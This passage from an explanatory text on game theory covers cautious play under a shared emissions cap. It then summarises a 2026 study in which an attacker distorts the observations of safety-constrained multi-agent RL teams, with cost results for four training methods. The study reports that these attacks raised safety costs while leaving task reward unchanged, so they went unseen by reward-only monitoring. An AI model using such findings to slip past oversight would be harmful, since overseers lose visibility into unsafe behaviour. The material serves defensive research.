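Under a shared limit, a player who wants to stay safe may not know which deviations are safe, because that depends on how the others play. The definition also assumes that the others won't react. David Friedman, in *A Problem with Nash Equilibrium*, objects that one player's choice affects which choices are available to the others, so they can't always keep playing as before. For example, if factory 1 uses more of the cap, a law-abiding factory 2 has to cut back.

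A mediator can help by announcing the probabilities with which it draws its recommendations. Each player can then calculate the expected loss from any deviation, but the result is correct only if the other players follow their recommendations.

Without a mediator, a cautious player could plan for the worst case. If factory 1 knows only that p2 is between 0.3 and 0.6, it must keep p1 at or below 0.4 to be sure of meeting the cap. If factory 2 has the same information about p1, both choose 0.4 and the total is 0.8. This is not a constrained equilibrium because either factory could safely add 0.2, though neither knows it.

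If the factories know nothing about each other, running clean is the only choice certain to be safe. When they do so, they earn more in total than at any equilibrium under the cap. But in the switching game, the same caution could keep players from adopting a standard that benefits both.

### When trained agents exceed their limits

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) examines what happens when members of a trained team are made to act unsafely. The agents had learned to maximise a common reward while keeping their safety costs within limits. After training, an attacker slightly distorted what some of them observed, so they still followed their trained policies but acted on false information. The attacker had full knowledge of the trained system, so the results describe bad cases more than typical faults.

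The experiments covered four training methods, including MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian from the previous section, and simulated tasks in locomotion, object handling and driving. The table gives average safety costs for six agents in an object-handling task, under a version of the attack that aimed to raise costs:

| Training method | No interference | One agent affected | Three agents affected |
|---|---|---|---|
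| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 8.3 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 46.8 |

In all eight cases with interference, the average reward was 0.1 to 2.1 percent higher than without it. Someone monitoring only the team's task performance would have noticed nothing wrong, so Zhu and colleagues recommend monitoring safety costs as well.

Random errors of the same maximum size did about as much damage as an adversary to two of the teams. With three agents affected, they raised the cost to 128.8 for MACPO and 46.9 for HASAC-Lag, although they also lowered the reward. The cost stayed at zero for MAPPO-Lagrangian and rose only to 8.1 for WCMASAC, so these two teams had trouble mainly when the interference was deliberate.

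Zhu and colleagues suggest that safety rules can make a team easier to attack, because agents that rely on one another to stay within shared limits become more predictable. But they compare only teams trained with safety constraints, so their results don't show that teams trained without them would be less vulnerable.

The experiments show that a cooperative team can keep its costs low in normal operation and still be unable to contain a breach by one member, but they are much weaker evidence about equilibria among selfish players. The affected agents didn't choose to break the limits, and they had no separate payoffs to make it worthwhile. A selfish player might do less damage than an attacker trying to cause harm, because it would do harm only where it profited. It might also do more, because it would fully control its own actions, while the attacker could only distort observations slightly.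 A more direct test would be to retrain one agent to maximise a reward of its own, without the safety limits, while the other agents' policies stay fixed.
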